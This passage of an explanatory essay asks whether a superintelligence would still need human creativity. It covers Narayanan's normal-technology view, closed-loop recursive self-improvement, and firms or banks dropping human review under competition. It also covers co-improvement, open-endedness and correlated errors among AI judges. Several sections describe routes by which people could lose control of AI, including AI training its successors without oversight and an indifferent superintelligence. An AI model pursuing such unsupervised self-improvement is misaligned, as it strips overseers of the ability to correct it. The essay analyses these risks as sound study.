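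Programming is a harder test because AI already writes much of the code. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that a person will answer for. AI has shortened the writing, but he says the other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved, and the number of employed software engineers is still growing.

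These examples show that a system can take over a profession's central task without taking over the profession. But people in these jobs can still notice many of the system's mistakes, and their employers have reason to pay them for it. The examples are much weaker evidence about systems that do better work than their reviewers and produce work too complicated for the reviewers to check.

### The condition in Narayanan's 2026 keynote

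In his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though he was not very worried about it.

Narayanan also argued that no milestone a company might reach in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. A new method has to become a useful product, then early adopters have to learn how to use it, and then whole organisations have to adapt. When factories began to use electricity, their owners replaced the steam engine with an electric generator but kept the old layout, and this did not work. It took about 40 years to develop factories that made proper use of electricity, with power wherever it was needed,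 machines arranged along an assembly line, and new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan expects the equivalent change for AI to take decades, and says it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and for that reason did not look further ahead. Narayanan has since been more specific about where the framework might fail. In September 2026 he commented on a chart Anthropic had published about how much of its own research it was automating. He wrote that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He expected people to keep doing the work between tasks, even if AI did every task they could specify. Narayanan called this human bottleneck essential for remaining in control, but added that "full RSI", a closed loop of recursive self-improvement, "is where this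 balance of agency can break". He suggested that regulators target this loop.

This is a real change of emphasis, but he still thinks self-improvement would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the system.

That reply is harder to defend for AI companies. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but the company that built it can use it for AI research the same day, without needing a customer and with few regulatory barriers. The need for chips and experiments would still limit the pace, but most of the delays in Narayanan's account would begin only when the company released the resulting system. By then, it might be far more capable than anything outside institutions had prepared for.

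### How institutions could give control away

External limits last only as long as people maintain them. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loans and requires an employee to review each decision. A rival drops the review, lends faster and charges less. The first bank loses customers until it drops the review too. AI now controls lending, though nobody decided that it should, and a bank that restored human review would be at a disadvantage.

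*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) includes this gradual route among the ways people might lose control of superintelligence. AI systems take over one economic, political or social function after another until people can't regain control. Co-author Andrea Miotti has called for a treaty banning superintelligence, so the authors are not neutral observers, but the mechanism does not depend on their politics.

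Narayanan's best protection against losing control is accountability, since customers and courts want a person to answer for the result. Yascha Mounk, the political scientist who interviewed him in Persuasion, accepted that existing companies find this hard to change, but asked why new companies couldn't organise themselves around AI from the beginning and leave less to human judgement. Narayanan described this as a key disagreement with critics who accept his timescale. Laws could require companies to have an accountable person, but they would have to cover the new companies too.

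Slow change doesn't guarantee that people will be in charge at the end. Electric factories took decades to develop, and afterwards there was no going back to steam. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published in 2026, likewise objects that gradual impact doesn't show that AI will resemble earlier technologies.

### Supervision as a choice

People can also decide how self-improvement happens. A company could have AI systems propose experiments and write code while researchers keep control of the process by choosing the goals, inspecting the results and approving each training run. The company would give up that control if it let AI systems choose the goals, train their successors and put them into service on their own.

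*Iron Makes Iron* makes a similar distinction. It defines weak recursion as using a technology as a key input to its own production, and using AI to improve AI is a long-standing practice. The author worries that fear of a runaway loop will lead governments to restrict all such work. But he calls it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical oversight, and he supports laws against it worldwide.

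The leading companies at least acknowledge the danger. In a statement Narayanan quotes, OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control, which would make it more important to secure and monitor the systems.

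Developers also choose how understandable their systems are. Zeki Doruk Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that present neural networks are hard to control because nobody can take them apart and understand or modify each component, as engineers do with almost everything else they build. He regards this as a fault of current methods that a different design could correct. If so, loss of control is not inevitable. But developers have so far chosen to build systems they can't take apart, because those systems perform so well.

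Competition gives companies a reason to drop human supervision of AI. Suppose two companies would both prefer a world in which researchers approve every training run, but either could double its speed by dropping the approvals. Dropping them lets a company take the lead if its rival keeps them, and keeps it from falling behind if its rival drops them too. Both companies therefore have a reason to drop the approvals, and both end up with the result they wanted to avoid.

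The strength of this incentive depends on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. If Thorstad is right, a company that supervises carefully might lose a few months, which it could perhaps make up later. If research can accelerate itself, even a small lead might become permanent. Amadori and colleagues find this belief among people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate all others. Companies would therefore be most tempted to remove supervision if an explosion were possible, which is also when people would most need it.

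If a rule required every company to keep human approvals, a company that kept them would no longer lose ground to one that dropped them. In September 2026 Narayanan described regulating the closed loop as more tractable than limiting computing power. Inspectors would have to check more than whether a person signs off on each step, because a company could meet that requirement by employing someone to approve hundreds of changes a day without time to read them.

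## The case that a collective superintelligence would need human creativity

A law could keep people in AI research even if they contributed nothing except signatures. The second claim is that they would contribute ideas the machines lacked, and it comes in at least four strengths. Imagine a million copies of one AI system designing batteries:

1. The copies draw on human work, because they learned their chemistry from papers that people wrote.
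2. The copies find better batteries with a hundred human chemists than they do alone.
3. The copies could build something that contributes what the chemists do, but keeping the chemists costs less.
4. Nothing the copies could ever build would originate what the chemists do.

Today's AI learned from human work, as hardly anyone disputes, but machines that learned from human writing might carry on without human writers, just as a chemist can carry on after her teacher dies. Whether the chemists improve the group could change from one year to the next, and so could whether they cost less than a substitute, since prices change. The dependence would be permanent only if the fourth statement were true.

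Most authors whose views are close to the second claim argue that mixed groups of people and AI do better, and several expect this to change. The argument about cost appears mainly in a forum post about simulating human society. Heylighen, who objected to the idea that AI would have a single fixed goal, comes closest to saying that people are irreplaceable.

### The global brain

Heylighen is one of a small group of theorists who predict a "global brain", an intelligence that belongs to the whole network of people and computers. In *The Global Brain*, he defines distributed intelligence as a problem-solving ability that no single person or computer has, and that emerges when many people and their devices coordinate.

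His model of how the network learns resembles a simple model of a nervous system. People and devices are points joined by links of different strengths. Problems, questions and opportunities, which he calls challenges, travel along the links. A link grows stronger whenever someone benefits from a challenge that arrived through it. For example, if a patient describes a rare symptom online, a nurse passes the description to a specialist, and the specialist recognises the disease, the links between the three grow stronger. The next such question then reaches the specialist sooner, so the network has improved without anyone redesigning it or becoming cleverer.

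Heylighen explained why people belong in this network in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's argument for the singularity. Like Chollet after him, he argued that a mind could not become superhuman in isolation, because intelligence grows out of constant, rich interaction with the outside world. He said a network of people, computers and other technologies would become superintelligent instead.

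The premise doesn't fully support the conclusion, because even if intelligence needs contact with the world, cameras, robots and automated laboratories could provide some of it. People provide most of it at present because they run the experiments and notice what goes wrong in hospitals and factories. The argument therefore gives a good reason to think that mixed groups of people and AI do better while people remain the best available means of observing the world and acting on it.

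Heylighen expected the global brain to acquire, within a few decades, practical versions of omniscience, omnipotence and even complete benevolence. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), he compared its emergence to the evolution of multicellular organisms from single cells. The global brain would include all of humanity, its technologies and most of the surrounding ecosystems. Some theorists in this tradition call the outcome a distributed singularity. They expect the network to coordinate the essential operations of civilisation, solve planetary problems that today's governments can't, and give people more freedom than they have ever had.

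The comparison with cells is less reassuring than it sounds. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, point out that when small units evolve into parts of larger ones, they often become simpler. Simple parts are easier to control, even though intelligent ones may be more useful to the whole. A body needs its cells, but most of them can do much less on their own than their single-celled ancestors could.

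Lenartowicz (2017), in *Creatures of the semiosphere*, examines the tradition's prediction that the coming superintelligence will include people and benefit them. According to the reasoning she reports, people are already here, so they can act as a selective pressure on new forms of intelligence, much as a breeder does on dogs, by adopting technologies that improve their lives and dropping the others. This reasoning relies on people's power to choose between technologies, so it would work just as well if people were entirely uncreative.

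Lenartowicz then questions the prediction. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, she suggests that the most advanced intelligence on Earth may be our social systems, not individual people. These systems emerged from symbolic communication as early as the Neolithic, and she argues that they can become autonomous agents. If so, they also exert selective pressure on technology and might favour different technologies from those people would choose. An advertising market, for example, rewards applications that hold users' attention, including ones that many users wish they could put down. Her paper sometimes appears in lists of work on the global brain, but she cautions against the forecast that people will be included.

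### Intelligence explosions as social events

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence produced new kinds of groups rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

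On this view, AI is the next step in the same sequence because language models learned from the record of human communication. Evans and his co-authors expect the next explosion to involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions, eventually trillions, of AI agents. They describe "centaurs", which are teams of people and agents. One person might direct many agents, one agent might serve many people, or the arrangement might change several times a day.

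Their other evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study, a group that included Evans and Agüera y Arcas examined two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the written steps often read like a discussion between different perspectives, with questions, disagreements, checks on each other's claims and eventual agreement. The researchers call this a "society of thought". Accuracy on hard problems improved when they prompted and amplified the conversational style, which suggests that the discussion helps to cause the success. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made this style more common.

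This is good evidence that reasoning benefits from several points of view. But it weakens the case for human involvement, because the points of view all came from one model, and a system that can produce its own critics has less need of human ones. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that meet a difficult task by copying themselves, giving each copy part of the work and combining the results. A society of this kind could consist entirely of machines. Nor does the historical pattern settle whether a superintelligence would need people. Earlier collectives consisted of people because no other members were available, so their history doesn't show how well people would compare with an alternative.

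The paper's statement that "humans remain in the loop", which seems to promise people a place, comes from a passage about government and is advice on how to design institutions. The paper argues that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, so institutions should have people and AI systems check one another. For instance, a labour ministry's AI might audit a company's hiring software. The paper predicts and recommends mixed groups of people and AI, but it does not try to prove that machines could not manage alone.

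### Co-superintelligence

In December 2025, Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, proposed in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers stop trying to remove people from AI research and instead build systems that are good at doing research with people. Under this approach, which they call co-improvement, people and AI would work together to choose problems, design benchmarks and experiments, run them and analyse the failures. They call the result they hope for co-superintelligence, in which AI helps people reach abilities beyond their present ones.

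They claim that this route is faster and safer than having AI improve itself alone. They argue that it is faster because people and AI currently excel at different things, and because progress depends on paradigm changes that nobody has found yet. Past changes, such as combining the ImageNet picture collection with the AlexNet neural network, took researchers a lot of work and many dead ends. They also argue that it is safer because people can steer the research at each step, whereas a system told to "solve AI" by itself might not account for what people need.

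Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people eventually "in all task metrics, and by a large margin", and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. Yet they also envision a world in which people are always a necessary part of decision-making. If machines did every task better, the research itself would not require human colleagues, so these views are compatible only if "necessary" describes a rule that people would have to make and enforce.

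The claim about speed still lacks a direct test. Clark, in his AI research newsletter *Import AI 437*, described co-improvement as "a sensible goal which may be hard to achieve". In October 2026, *Aligning Autoresearch* repeated that co-improvement "looks like the fastest and safest way towards superintelligence" and presented a training method that should help. The method builds models of users from records of real conversations. AI agents then practise on programming tasks in which the user clarifies the request, gives feedback and changes the requirements along the way. These agents did significantly better than the baselines. The result shows that developers can train an agent to collaborate better, but it does not test whether a team that includes people makes discoveries faster than a fully automated one.

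Narayanan adopted the word "co-superintelligence" at the end of his keynote in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argues that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit people's performance at most tasks. We would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient world, although our brains are no better. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. He thinks people who use AI can win a race against AI that acts alone for the foreseeable future, but concedes that this might become impossible in some distant future.

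Narayanan also suggests why people might stay ahead in creative work. AI learns best when a program can check its answers, and nobody knows how to check creativity automatically. People may build their ideas from a small stock of reusable concepts, which they can rework while thinking about a problem. That would explain why sleeping on a problem often helps. Narayanan says today's AI systems can't rework their concepts in this way. He presents these ideas as hypotheses that still need testing.

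A team of people and AI should never produce worse ideas than the same AI alone, because it can always ignore its human members. But it may produce them more slowly, which matters in a race. If the AI finishes an experiment in an hour and then waits until morning for a person's opinion, the team does better only if that opinion is worth more than the experiments the AI could have run overnight. Faster machines could run more experiments in that time, so people would have to contribute more to make up for the delay.

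### Exploiting and exploring

A collective of brilliant machines might still lack something because discovery requires two activities that compete for time. Exploitation means using and refining what already works, as when a battery company improves its best lithium cell by another 2%. Exploration means trying something whose value nobody knows, such as an untested chemistry. The company needs both, because if it only exploits, it will eventually have a nearly perfect version of an outdated battery, and if it only explores, it will never have a product to sell.

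Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, illustrates the difficulty. The method strengthens actions that have already brought rewards. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that in a small, unchanging world, the system ends up repeating the same actions in the same situations, so it sees nothing new and stops learning. In a large world, the most valuable behaviour may be so complicated that the system would almost never find it by chance, and without a first success there is no reward to learn from. Developers can reward the system for curiosity, but there are endless new things to be curious about, and someone still has to choose a direction.

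However much a model reads, some discoveries still require someone to do an experiment. A model that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which contributed to the development of quantum physics, would have had no way to predict the result.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think other agents can supply the missing direction. When cheetahs became faster, speed became more valuable to their prey, and faster prey then made speed more valuable to cheetahs. Each side gave the other something new to learn just by exploiting its own strengths. Programs that play games against copies of themselves benefit in the same way, because their opponents are always at their level. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn nothing about which moves were better.

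Contests like these can stop producing new strategies. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the useful strategies shrink as skill increases, leaving a small set in which each beats another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The paper concludes that innovation that continually builds on itself needs richer relationships, including cooperation, imitation and groups within groups. Human culture has produced this kind of innovation, and groups of artificial agents had not done so by 2024. This helps the case for people, since humanity is the only collective that has demonstrably kept inventing for thousands of years. But the paper's purpose is to find out how to recreate those relationships among machines, and its theory does not require the agents to be human.

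### Open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give endless exploration an exact definition. They imagine a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or strategies, and an observer who tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output meets two conditions:

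- It is novel: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is some *T*′ still further on with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. However much the observer has seen, harder surprises are still to come.
- It is learnable: E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise fails the first condition. Once a viewer has learned that the picture is uniform noise, nothing on the screen will be more surprising than anything else. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it fails the second, because having seen the old channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one. Whether something counts as open-ended also depends on who is watching. A series of ever better aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and familiar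 to an alien that already knew all about aircraft.

The DeepMind researchers argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. To outperform every person, it needs knowledge and methods that people do not have, and people acquire new knowledge by open-ended invention. They say that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended, because such a model learns from a fixed collection of data, and an observer who had also learned that collection would eventually stop being surprised by its output. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is open-ended, but only within that game. Another DeepMind agent, AdA, trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, but its novelty began to level off after about a month.

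People have two roles in this account. A system that explores everything may end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins, so it needs a way to judge what is interesting, and language models learned theirs from human writing. People are also the most important observers, because the aim is to produce things they find valuable and understand well enough to oversee.

Neither role means that machines would run out of ideas without living people. Hughes and colleagues think that only a few steps may remain before AI systems become open-ended. They describe several routes in which a model replaces the human judge, including systems that set their own tasks and programs that evolve better programs. Having people guide the search is one option among these. They even mention that a superintelligence with a better memory than ours might keep finding its own work new and learnable after people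 could no longer follow it. They make a strong case that a superintelligence must explore, but they don't settle who would do the exploring.

### Why similar minds miss the same things

The case for human explorers needs a reason to think that more machines would not do just as well. The most precise reason is that copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that *N* judges estimate some quantity, such as how long a new battery will last, and somebody averages their answers. If the judges are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the errors tend to cancel out, and a larger group gives a better average. Now suppose that any two judges' errors have a correlation of *c*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent judges:

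*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview people in clusters, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. With a million copies and *c* = 0.5, it gives 1,000,000 / 500,000.5, or about 2. With a hundred people and *c* = 0.05, it gives 100 / 5.95, or about 17. Each judge's error has a part that everybody shares and a part of its own. Averaging removes the individual parts but not the shared part, so at *c* = 0.5 even an infinite number of copies would count as only two.

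These correlations are illustrative, but copies of one model plausibly share more errors than people do. The copies learned from the same data in the same way, while people grow up in different places, have different jobs and care about different things. Researchers have also found that AI models tend to produce similar outputs, which is called homogenisation.

Suppose further that a person and a machine are equally accurate individually, that the two groups' errors are unrelated, and that the final answer weights each group by its reliability. Adding the hundred chemists to the million copies would then raise the total from about 2 independent judges to about 19. This gain depends on equal accuracy. If the machine's errors are typically ten times smaller, one independent machine judge counts as much as a hundred human ones, because reliability here is inversely proportional to the square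 of the typical error. The copies then count as about 200 independent human judges, and adding the hundred chemists improves the total by only about 8%, so a collective that needed a quick answer might decide without them.

The formula applies to averaged judgements, so it is only an analogy for the search for ideas. Diversity can matter even more in a search, because a search succeeds if one member finds something good, even if everyone else fails. If all million copies dismiss a promising chemistry for the same reason, none of them will try it. If each of a hundred people has an independent 1% chance of trying it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

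It can also matter less in a very large group, because a search needs only a few unusual members, and a group that size can have them even if most of its members are alike. If one copy in ten thousand happened to try the neglected chemistry, a hundred copies in a million would try it. Developers could also give the copies different data or goals, so the argument is convincing only if this engineered diversity is a poor substitute for human diversity.

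### Whether a copy of people would do

The forum post *AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligence that wanted human variety would keep real people because it could not simulate that variety well enough. The post assumes that a superintelligence would want to learn as much as possible. It points out that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to let them run. In billiards, for example, predicting the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravitational pull of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe. Human society is presumably harder to predict than billiard balls.

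The post adds that a simulation detailed enough to be accurate might contain conscious people, so switching it off would amount to killing them. This would restrain only a superintelligence that cared about those people.

A commenter replied that the same reasoning would equally justify turning people into computers to calculate pi, since a machine that wanted to know as much as possible could only learn more digits by computing them. The post's author answered that the machine would prefer complex subjects such as humanity. Another objection in the comments was that it could create subjects far more interesting than anything that already exists. Others accepted that it would need some real people to check its simulations against, but one of them expected this need to end once the simulations were accurate.

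The argument also sets the wrong standard for replacing someone. A publisher who loses a novelist needs another good novelist, not a machine that predicts what the first one would have written next. Similarly, the machines would need a source of ideas as varied and valuable as ours, not an exact copy of humanity. The post mostly treats people as something to study, so a superintelligence that followed its advice might observe them closely without ever asking them for an idea.

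A more modest version of the argument, which claims only that people are too complex to simulate cheaply, avoids some of these objections. Eight billion varied minds already exist, and each runs on about as much power as a light bulb. But this cost advantage would disappear if machines became cheap enough. If a machine substitute for one chemist cost a thousand times as much as employing the chemist, and its cost halved every two years, it would be slightly cheaper than the chemist after twenty years.

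Showing that no substitute for human creativity could ever exist would require something like a proof. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026), a speculative preprint, offers a mathematical limit that looks at first like one. If a machine follows fixed rules from a fixed starting point, a short program can reproduce everything the machine will ever do from just the rules, the starting point and the number of steps. In this sense, the machine never produces information that was not there from the beginning. Linking a finite number of such machines does not remove this limit, because together they form one larger machine with fixed rules.

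However, the preprint treats every physical system as fixed in this sense, including human brains, so adding people to the machines would only make the collective larger. A machine that measures the outside world also takes in information that was not in its starting point, so the limit does not apply to an AI-run laboratory as it does to a sealed computer. Hegelich and colleagues conclude instead that members of a collective must overlap enough to understand one another and differ enough to have something to say. People might meet that condition better than a second copy of the same AI would, but so might an AI with a different history. To show that the collective needs people rather than a different AI, one would have to identify something in people that no machine could have, which Hegelich and colleagues do not try to do.

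## The case that a superintelligence could replace human creativity

The opposing case is that machines could supply everything people bring to the search for ideas. The shortest version of this argument relies only on the definition of "superintelligence".

### The argument from definition

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes scientific creativity, so a machine that ran out of ideas without human help would not meet it. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would still need human creativity must either deny that such a system is possible or exempt creativity from the definition's comparison with humans.

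A definition cannot settle whether something can be built. A perpetual motion machine, by definition, runs forever without fuel, but nobody can build one. Similarly, if finding new ideas requires people, machines alone will never be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, however good they become at everything else. The argument therefore only changes the question from whether a superintelligence would need human ideas to whether machines alone could be superintelligent, and answering it requires the same evidence.

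Even if such a system is possible, it might still gain from human help. Genewein and colleagues treat human obsolescence, the point at which people add virtually nothing, as a higher bar than superintelligence, and potentially a much higher one. They reason that people who use AI might keep extending their own abilities long after machines become superintelligent.

The other option is to give creativity a special status, but this supports the claim of dependence only if the status makes a difference to the ideas produced. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) discusses a strong standard, under which a machine is truly creative only if its creativity is as genuine as a person's. A critic might add that genuine creativity requires consciousness, or a life of one's own, and that machines have neither. Even so, a collective that wants a better battery needs a good design, whether or not the designer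 was genuinely creative.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace described such a difference in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow a chain of mathematical reasoning but could not anticipate a new truth. She was warning readers against exaggerated hopes for this one machine. Elsewhere in the notes, she imagined people inventing formulas at random and running them through the engine. She thought this would produce results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, but doubted that they would be of much practical use.

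In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace had described the machines she had evidence about and had not proved a limit on all machines. If any digital computer could originate ideas, an Analytical Engine with enough memory and speed could imitate it. Another version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they were taught. Others say that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, and that this objection wrongly assumes that people see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know it.

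Surprise alone is weak evidence of creativity. Turing wrote a small program that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would answer next. The program was unpredictable, but nobody had a use for its numbers. His remarks about learning are a better answer to Lovelace. He expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. People can therefore order a machine to find something they could not have described. AI systems have since found faster ways to multiply matrices, for example, and the people who ran the search could recognise a faster method without already knowing one. They still chose the problem and decided what would count as success.

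Defenders of Lovelace can respond by setting a stricter standard for creativity. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) describes a test from 2001 that a machine passes only if its designer cannot explain how it produced its output. One criticism is that no machine could pass, because anyone who could build it could also explain its output, given enough time. A person would fail too if a neuroscientist with unlimited time could trace each of their ideas to its causes. Failing such a test would not show that a machine lacks good ideas.

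Turing also offered an analogy that closely fits the claim that a superintelligence would depend on human creativity. He compared Lovelace's machine to a piano string, which sounds when a hammer strikes it and then falls silent. When a neutron enters a nuclear reactor below its critical size, the disturbance also dies away, but above that size it keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

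Suppose that each idea in a collective of machines leads on average to 0.8 further ideas. One idea from a person then produces five in total, including the original:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 5

If each idea leads machines to 0.99 others on average, one human idea produces a total of 100 before the machines need another. If each leads to more than one, the total has no limit. Machines will always depend on human ideas only if the average always stays below one. But they would need fewer human ideas as the average approached one, so people could become a minor source of ideas long before they became unnecessary. Turing compared this threshold to the critical size of an atomic pile, but he did not claim to have shown that machines could cross it. He described the analogy as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

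### Evolution and the brain

The best reason to expect that machines could match human creativity is that humans are physical systems too. Evolution produced human creativity without understanding or intending anything. So no law of nature prevents a physical system from being creative, and the process that builds a creative system doesn't have to be creative itself.

Turing proposed to imitate evolution. He would write a simple program resembling a child's mind, teach it, and keep the changes that made it learn better. These changes would serve as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement would replace natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy instead of waiting for a helpful random change.

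Some critics used mathematical logic to argue that human minds have something machines lack. Kurt Gödel had proved that any sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, and Turing had found related limits on computers. Turing replied that nobody had proved people to be free of such limits. He added that a person might outwit one machine on one question, but another machine could be cleverer, and nobody could outwit all machines at once.

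The argument from evolution doesn't establish when a machine with human creativity could be built or how much it would cost. Bostrom estimated in the 1990s that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the largest supercomputers passed the higher figure several years ago. He also thought that a machine modelled on the brain would need suitable learning rules, plenty of sensory information and the right initial structure. That structure could be very hard to reproduce if each human ability relies on its own complicated inborn circuitry. Creative people also evolved in societies, so a builder might have to reproduce something like a culture as well as a brain.

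A physical difference between people and machines could still matter. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. A chemist who has ten minutes to explain a month of experiments must find the idea that connects them. Machines that can send each other all the data may never have to look for that idea. If Lawrence is right, this could make machines worse at finding new ideas, but developers could respond by slowing the connections between some of their machines. Models trained on human writing also seem to reason with human abstractions to some degree, though Genewein and colleagues think it unclear whether this is enough.

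Human creativity arises from physical processes, which is strong evidence that machines could someday build something able to originate what people do. People could still be the cheaper source of ideas for a long time.

### Building a variety of minds

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept for the sake of argument that even a superintelligence would benefit from diverse perspectives. But they argue that people "aren't the best possible way to produce diverse advice", because a superintelligence could design many kinds of AI mind that differed from one another far more than people do and used much less energy. They suspect that people who expect an AI to keep humans around start with an outcome they like, then look for reasons why an AI would want it. They recommend asking what the AI wants and how it could get that most efficiently.

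The formula for correlated judges makes their argument precise. A million copies of one system count as only about 2 independent judges if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that a builder varies their data, structure and goals until the correlation falls to 0.01. The million systems then count as about 100:

1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.01) ≈ 100

The hundred human chemists, with a correlation of 0.05, counted as about 17. If they are as accurate as the machines and their errors are unrelated to the machines' errors, adding them raises the total to about 117, so they are still useful. But the builder could gain more by reducing the correlation among the machines to 0.008, for a total of about 125 without any people.

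Correlations among present AI systems are far above 0.01. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. At that correlation, even an infinite number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. Using models from different families did not remove the shared errors.

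AI models may become more alike as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found that different models' answers on standard creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

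However, nobody built these models to disagree. Their developers train them on much of the same public text and reward similar kinds of helpfulness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests both as reasons why three companies' models made similar forecasting errors. The measurements show that using models from several companies is a poor way to get variety, but they are weaker evidence about a superintelligence that tried to make minds differ.

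Measured similarity also depends on the researchers' choices. Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that conclusions can change drastically with which models and questions researchers include and how often they assume independent models would agree. Two students who both miss the hardest exam question have not necessarily copied from each other. If AI systems fail together because a question is hard, people may fail on it too, in which case adding people would help less than the formula suggests.

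### Blind spots that the builder passes on

A superintelligence that designs other minds can deliberately vary only what it thinks of varying. Suppose it designs a thousand kinds of mind, and all of them learn chemistry from a simulator it wrote, which gets one class of reactions wrong. The minds may disagree about everything else, but they will all reject batteries that depend on those reactions. The superintelligence cannot discover the fault by comparing their opinions, but a chemist who had seen one of the reactions in a test tube would notice it.

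A robot with a test tube could notice too. The builder could also leave part of the design to chance and so obtain minds it would never have thought of. Turing recommended including a random element in learning machines, and noted that evolution searches in a similar way. People also share blind spots, because they have similar brains. They would still be useful as an outside check, especially where experiments are slow or impossible, but the builder would need them only if it had no other way to obtain minds or evidence independent of its own assumptions.

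Variety can also make it harder for AI systems to share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues point out that similar systems can share it directly, for example by averaging the adjustments that each one's experience makes to its network. Very different systems may have to explain their discoveries to one another, as people do. A collective might therefore prefer members that are nearly alike and get its variety from people, who are already different. Relying on people would be more efficient only until the collective found a better way to combine what different AI systems learn.

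### Ideas whose value depends on people

The value of a song, a holiday or a constitution depends at least partly on the people who will live with it, whereas a battery stores the same amount of energy whether or not anyone likes it. A superintelligence trying to produce good songs for people would have to find out what they enjoy. It could learn a great deal from records of their past choices, but tastes change, and people often don't know whether they will like something new until they have tried it.

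If a decision is legitimate only because people made it, nothing can take their place, not even a perfect prediction of what they would decide. A government that could predict every vote correctly would still not have held an election.

This need is real, but it depends on the superintelligence's goal. A system that aims to serve people needs to consult them, while one whose only goal is more computing power has no use for their taste in music. The reply therefore cannot show that an indifferent superintelligence would depend on us. It also addresses only how ideas are judged, not where they come from.

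### When a simulation becomes a person

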